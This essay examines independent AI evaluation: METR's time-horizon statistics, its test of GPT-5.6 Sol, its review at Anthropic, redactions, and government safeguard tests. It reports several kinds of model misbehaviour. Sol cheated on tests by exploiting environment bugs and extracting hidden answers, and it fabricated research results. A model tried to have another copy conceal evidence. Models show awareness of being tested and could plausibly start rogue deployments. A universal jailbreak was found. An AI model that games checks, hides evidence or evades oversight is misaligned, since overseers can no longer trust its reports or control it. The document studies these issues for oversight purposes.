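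The case for starting early is that institutions take time to build. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. Local businessmen responded by founding an inspection association, which grew into the first of the TÜV testing organisations. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a fund that would choose the assessors, with formal standards and accreditation to follow. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. However, the founders of the first TÜV acted only after an explosion, and the cause of a boiler failure is much easier to agree on than the cause of a model's bad behaviour.

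The sepsis model provides better support, because the Michigan researchers found its faults without any harmonised standard. They stated their definition of sepsis, so others could dispute it. Waiting also has a drawback. If major AI models appear about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, four more could be released in the 16 months that the Omnibus added.

How long to wait for agreed standards should depend on the consequences of the result. A regulator that intends to ban a product for failing a test needs criteria that the company could have known beforehand, while an evaluator who publishes findings only needs to explain the method well enough for others to challenge it. The code of practice roughly follows this approach, as it calls for external evaluations now, while the AI Office is still deciding how to judge the evaluators.

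## When a test gives no reliable number: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, is an outside evaluator that AI developers already work with. In June 2026 it ran its standard test of software skills on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. The result was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement.

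METR could not get a reliable number despite having good access. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its agent software and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire on risk. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies and accepts free computing credits, but no payment, from the major AI companies.

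METR's independence was limited because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential material and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

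### How METR fits a time horizon

The test estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

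The version of the test that METR used for Sol has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The model attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

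ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The fit gives α, which is higher for more able models, and β, which is higher if success falls quickly as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 6 and β = 0.75, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same curve predicts 82 per cent success on tasks of 64 minutes and 18 per cent on tasks of 17 hours.

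To locate the crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails, and it has been running out of the second kind. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that, with an interval this wide, nobody could tell whether progress had really accelerated. When METR tested Sol, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was already warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

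### Three ways to score a cheating model

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

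How these runs are counted matters so much because they affect the few long tasks. Suppose a model attempts each of the five longest tasks six times, and of the 30 runs, 9 succeed honestly, 6 fail honestly and 15 involve cheating. These run counts are invented, but the estimates for Sol in the last two columns are METR's.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval |
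|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 9 of 30, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 9 of 15, or 60% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 24 of 30, or 80% | Over 270 hours | METR gave none |

If the model succeeds in less than half of its runs on the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent within the range that METR can test. If it succeeds in more than half, the crossing point probably lies beyond the longest tasks, which take people up to about 30 hours, and the estimate becomes an extrapolation. The 270-hour estimate is about nine times that length. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

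Each of these rules can bias the result. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done as instructed, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task without cheating. For someone trying to establish the most a model could do, underestimating it is the dangerous error. Counting cheating as success credits the model for attacking the test, which is a real skill but not the one being tested. Discarding the runs is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly on tasks it couldn't solve, the remaining runs overstate its ability.

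METR's usual rule is probably the best of the three for comparing models, but its 11.3-hour estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR found. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review them, but any cheating they miss still counts as a success. METR also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

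METR still assessed Sol's risk, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts Sol below the lower "High" threshold.

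So the developer supplied the criterion and part of the evidence, and the rest of the case was an expectation that Sol would resemble its predecessors. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is an informed judgement to which METR's own test contributed little. The lack of a reliable number had no visible consequence. OpenAI began a limited preview on the day METR's report appeared, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the limits to a US government request.

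### Faulty tasks and a doubtful yardstick

A model that copies the expected answer from hidden source code raises its score without showing any skill at the task, which destroys the score's construct validity. Badly made tasks can also destroy it, even when no model cheats. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent, or about 16 per cent of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Because flawed tests lower a model's score and prior exposure raises it, no simple adjustment can correct an old score.

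Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors even though their questions have definite answers. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42 per cent of them.

Such errors matter more as models improve. If one task in a hundred is broken, a model that fails half the tasks looks only slightly worse than it should. For a model that fails one in a hundred, the broken task doubles the apparent failure rate. METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon.

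Another difficulty with time horizons is that human time may not be a good measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The relationship can be even weaker outside software. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success in tasks that involved understanding videos.

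Across all of METR's software tasks, though, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this may not hold for longer tasks, because the curve may change shape. An estimate of 270 hours assumes that the curve keeps its shape at lengths for which METR has no tasks.

### From the test to real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects more broadly that the tasks are too contrived for the graph to reveal much of substance. Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed several ways the tasks differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. The model does not have to deal with other agents and seldom has to economise on a scarce resource, and few tasks punish mistakes. Witkin also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and too unusual.

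The statistical reanalysis does not settle this dispute, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real ones and then test whether the time humans take predicts success on them. Witkin goes too far in dismissing a measure that predicts success on the suite so well, but he is right that a model can do well on METR's tasks and badly at a programmer's actual job.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the gap. It estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. A model with an 11-hour horizon on comparable work would succeed more than half the time in both groups. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent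 for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data of this kind that forecasts from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's tasks come from its own staff's work, and both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. The success rates also at least doubled in seven months, so Naam's argument is a much stronger objection to reading METR's hours literally than to the claim that models are improving fast.

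METR has itself found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. In November 2026 it released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised. However, scores on such tasks depend on the judgement of METR's staff, which another laboratory may not be able to reproduce.

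Test results can also fail to predict behaviour in use because the model recognises the test. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test may have a lower rate of misconduct in testing than in use. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Evaluators with access to the chain of thought can look for passages that mention a test, but finding none proves little, because a model need not write down everything that influences its behaviour. Records of ordinary use are a better check, but usually only the developer has them.

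### How many trials a rare failure needs

For many uses, success half the time is irrelevant. A company that gives an agent access to its payments wants to know whether the agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks. A test with no failures is weaker evidence against such rare disasters than it looks.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

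(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why the 300 error-free loan-model runs in the earlier example were still compatible with an error rate of about 1 per cent. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and one failure in those trials raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a service that handles 10 million requests a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

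The rule fails if the trials are not independent, and repeated runs of a model on the same task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if they were, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. METR gives a similar example for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

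An evaluator who runs 100 prompts 300 times each therefore does not have 30,000 independent trials. The usual correction for samples that come in clusters is

effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With n = 30,000, m = 300 and an assumed correlation of 0.5, there are only about 200 effective trials. The upper bound is then 1.5 per cent, or 150 times higher than the evaluator thought. New prompts would improve the bound far more than further repeats.

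Test results also stop being independent when somebody chooses the inputs. Finding no failures on ordinary requests puts no bound on the failure rate when an attacker rephrases a request until one version works. Evaluators have to search for such failures deliberately, and how few they find depends on how hard and skilfully they search.

### Results that arrive late

Large samples, good tasks and human volunteers all take time. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model, although the runs themselves should need only about a day. Staff also have to work out how to get the best performance from the model, repair broken tasks and review suspected cheating. METR does not manage to cover every important release, and in August 2026 its page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

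Building a harder test is slower. METR (2026) wrote in January that its new suite already had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and that it was prioritising raising the ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update with longer tasks, came out on 20 November, almost ten months later. At the pace that Gomez and colleagues estimate, that is enough time for two or three major releases.

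Experiments with people have the longest delays. The most direct way to find out whether AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work is to randomly assign them to work with or without it and compare what they achieve. This design answers the question far better than a multiple-choice biology test could. A trial of this kind, with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, was published in February 2026 but tested models from mid-2025. Developers had released stronger models by then, and a finding of little or no benefit from the older models would not have applied to the newer ones.

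### Why proof cannot yet replace testing

A mathematical proof covers every case, so it would avoid the problem of sample size. It works for the loan model's rule that a higher income never raises the estimated risk, because the model is a fixed formula with a limited number of inputs and the rule is easy to write as an inequality.

Proving something similar about an AI agent would require a formal model of the whole system. The network is an enormous mathematical function, and the agent also includes the software that runs the network, passes it information and carries out its actions. A proof would also need a formal description of the environment. For an agent that browses the web and writes to customers, this would have to cover websites that don't exist yet and people who may try to deceive it. Somebody would also have to write the desired property in mathematical terms. "Never sends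 data to an address that is not on this list" can be made precise, but "never gives meaningful help to someone making a weapon" contains at least two words whose meaning experts would dispute.

A proof covers only what these descriptions include. Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment, and a formal model of how METR meant that environment to work would not have included those bugs.

Proof is more useful for the simpler software around a model. Engineers could prove that a gateway blocks every connection to an unlisted address, provided the hardware and operating system behave as assumed. They would still need tests to find out whether an agent can do harm through the listed addresses.

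### Claims that weak tests can support

Defenders of current testing reply that many decisions do not need a precise number. In an earlier evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is wide, but even 350 minutes is less than one working day. METR also found no change in the model's design or training that was critical to risk, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors with respect to automating AI research or spreading beyond human control. An imprecise measurement is enough when all the plausible values are far below the level that would cause concern, but METR had no dependable upper limit for Sol.

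A lower limit on a model's ability is easier to defend than an upper one. If a model completes a 20-hour task without cheating, and reviewers have checked how it did so, this shows that it can do such work. Even many failures cannot show with the same confidence that a model is incapable, because better instructions or tools might have led to success. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one.

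Comparisons between models are also more reliable than the hour estimates. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Someone who rejects the claim that a model can do "12 hours of work" can still accept that it is well ahead of last year's. A developer could use limited findings like these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, as long as it stops relying on them when the model changes.

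METR took the circumstances of Sol's misconduct as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice more serious problems, such as a model that systematically sought power. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI caught relevant incidents by monitoring its own staff's use and told METR about them. OpenAI had also refrained from training the model against its chain of thought, training that would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions.

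The argument implies, as METR accepts, that if the next model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. According to METR, a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

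## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each company agreed to be assessed as a whole, separately from any product launch. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

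Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. It also gave METR non-public information about the models' abilities, the pace of progress, and how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness agents could achieve to increase substantially within months.

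The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it. This was an improvement on METR's usual terms, and a month later OpenAI's staff again had to approve the report on Sol. In the pilot, the companies could still influence the result in other ways. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether any company joined besides the four that finished.

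METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

### Eleven weeks on one question

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change AI had caused, and whether a bottleneck was likely to slow progress.

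Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, as in its other risk assessments. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. A company can still withdraw access from a donation-funded evaluator that reaches an unwelcome conclusion, even though there is no fee to withhold.

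That access was unusually deep. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical data on the efficiency of algorithms and on the computing power used for training
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that staff and agents produced
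- internal surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on a scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR relied heavily on Anthropic staff, especially two researchers who, it believes, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Bank validators depend on model developers for information in much the same way. METR would have needed far longer without the researchers' help, but working this way also let two Anthropic employees influence which data METR saw and how it understood the data.

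### The measured acceleration

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth before October 2025

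The result was a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, if Anthropic's models had previously gained 10 points a year, they would now be gaining 19. The last column of this table shows, for each ratio, how many months the same progress would have taken at the old rate.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
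| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |

The confidence interval covers chance variation within METR's method. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the lower end means hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included.

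One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If its models had actually been gaining 13 points a year instead of 10, a current gain of 19 would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.5. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, its own trend may be the better guide to real progress. These explanations have opposite implications, and choosing between them affects the result more than most of the statistical uncertainty does.

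METR's estimate is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, because it also includes newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains that three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. thezvi considers it untenable, once the internal models are included, to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace, though someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Outsiders cannot test the internal models, so they cannot reproduce the calculation that refutes the argument.

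The index is also limited to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR accepts that progress on messier work may have been slower, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Agents had also done worse on such work in METR's time-horizon research. Useful research may therefore have accelerated by less than the 1.9 measured on the index.

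### What METR judged without measuring it

METR's main conclusion is a judgement based on the index and everything else its staff saw. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the assessment team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

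The cause is less certain than the speed. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not been growing any faster than before, which rules out an obvious explanation, since more computing power usually produces better models. But a company can also progress faster because it hires more researchers or has a good idea, and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The 80 per cent therefore applies to October 2026, and the share for the whole year may have been lower.

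Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

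A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true. Suppose half of a research project is writing code and the other half is waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, and a different split would produce a very different figure, so polls like these cannot confirm the doubling.

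Researchers told METR that AI mostly helped as an assistant. In METR's understanding, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

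thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. METR's published evidence is too thin for such a forecast. It covers one year of faster growth and cannot exclude a ratio close to 1.1. It does undermine the assumption that AI would have little effect on research speed for now. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecast thezvi cites, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

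### Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, the company's own written assessment of the dangers of its models and of its safeguards. Anthropic had released the report, which covered the period up to 15 July, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

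METR could compare the public report with a private version. In public, Anthropic had described a considerable gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR found that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

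Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could just as easily have understood it to mean 1.3. A verifier who compared the sentence with the central estimate would have passed it, and only someone who had read both versions could see how much the shorter one left out. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the company had little basis for claiming to be below two.

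Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), whereas METR's November figure compared the growth of an index with its growth in an earlier period. If the 80 per cent applies to the increase above the old rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and growth without that contribution would be 1.18 times the old rate. The added AI help would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. A developer that sets a threshold at "a factor of two" has to say which comparison it means.

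METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. METR later gained access to Anthropic's underlying data, so in November it could offer its own estimate as well as a critique.

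Neither November report obliges Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the policy and the assessment, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, say where it stood against the policy, and announce further safety measures. A comparison with METR's figures will be most useful if Anthropic gives a range for its estimate this time.

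### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR submitted a full assessment of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

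Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish explained that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers a plan for going faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

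The safety argument is reasonable for technical details, because a competitor that learned which methods had produced the gains could copy them. It seems harder to apply to the results of a staff survey. Readers cannot tell how much of the missing material was technical. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it a commercial reason to remove many of the same passages. Anyone who trusts the published result therefore has to trust both METR's reading of the evidence and Anthropic's reasons for withholding some of it.

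METR acknowledged that the assessment does not achieve transparency about evidence, because the public cannot judge the material for itself, compare it with other sources or draw its own conclusions. People therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. This is a serious loss because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR's description fits a mixed body of evidence just as well.

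A second evaluator could check such a report without its being published, by reading all 100 pages under a duty of confidentiality and saying whether the conclusions follow. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the full report. Either review would test METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details, although a congressional committee may be less able than a technical reviewer to keep the details secret or to judge them.

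### The embedded evaluators

On 15 October, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement for embedded evaluators. McCandlish stressed that the assessment had begun well before this commitment and was not part of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September and named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, and OpenAI has its own terms.

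The new arrangement has three tiers of access and provides for six METR staff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also have roles. The most important change from the assessment is that Anthropic may now redact only information in set categories.

How much this helps will depend on how broad the categories are and who decides what belongs in them. A category for "training methods" would protect a new algorithm but leave an estimate of its effect in the report. One for "commercially sensitive information" could cover most of what Anthropic removed in November. If Anthropic alone decides whether a passage fits, it can stretch even a narrow category.

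METR had published its working conditions on 14 October, the day before the announcement. One of them is the right to tell readers whether a company used its redaction rights, and whether any findings depend significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right in both November reports. Such disclosure prevents a company from passing off a heavily redacted report as complete, but readers still cannot see the missing evidence.

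One objection to the arrangement is that six people cannot cover a large laboratory. The assessment took about 28 person-weeks to study one question, with generous help from Anthropic's experts. At that rate, six people who each work 46 weeks a year, or 276 person-weeks in total, could complete roughly ten such studies if they did nothing else. That would be a substantial programme, but it would leave little time for monitoring Anthropic's agents from day to day. It would also occupy about a fifth of METR's staff at a single company.

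The few examiners who work on site at a large US bank check whether the bank's validators and internal auditors are doing their jobs, and examine selected files themselves, rather than repeating every validation. Six embedded evaluators could cover far more of Anthropic this way than by running every test, provided the company has internal reviewers independent enough to be worth checking.

METR has less power than a bank examiner, however. An examiner works for the government, has a legal right to the bank's records and stays whether or not the bank approves, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but a bank supervisor can act on a confidential finding by ordering the bank to change. METR cannot give Anthropic orders, and its main influence comes from what it publishes, so each redaction weakens it more than confidentiality weakens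 an examiner.

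## Outside checks on OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI, like Anthropic, decides which outsiders may examine its unreleased models. In 2026 it gave access to government institutes that tested models before release, researchers who investigated a serious incident, and four organisations that agreed in November to assess specific safety questions using internal records.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's usual terms for outside assessors. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them regardless of what they find, though some decline. Depending on the test, they may get early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards or the raw chain of thought. One contract excerpt treats anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential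 information. If OpenAI keeps that model for internal use, the assessor needs written permission to tell anyone about the discovery.

### Government tests and the dispute over GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some advanced models before public release. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers' fees. But the developer decides which versions they test, how long they have, and whether to act on the results.

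AISI tested GPT-5.5 and rated it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld its similarly capable Mythos model from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to keep its most dangerous abilities from ordinary users.

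AISI tested those safeguards too. After six hours of expert red teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat them), it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's refusals for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not test that version properly.

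OpenAI's statement covers only the jailbreaks that testers had already found. Blocking those shows that they were fixed, but an attacker will look for a new one. To find out how hard finding a new one had become, AISI would have had to repeat its search on the final version. Even a search several times as long as the original six hours could have fitted into a week.

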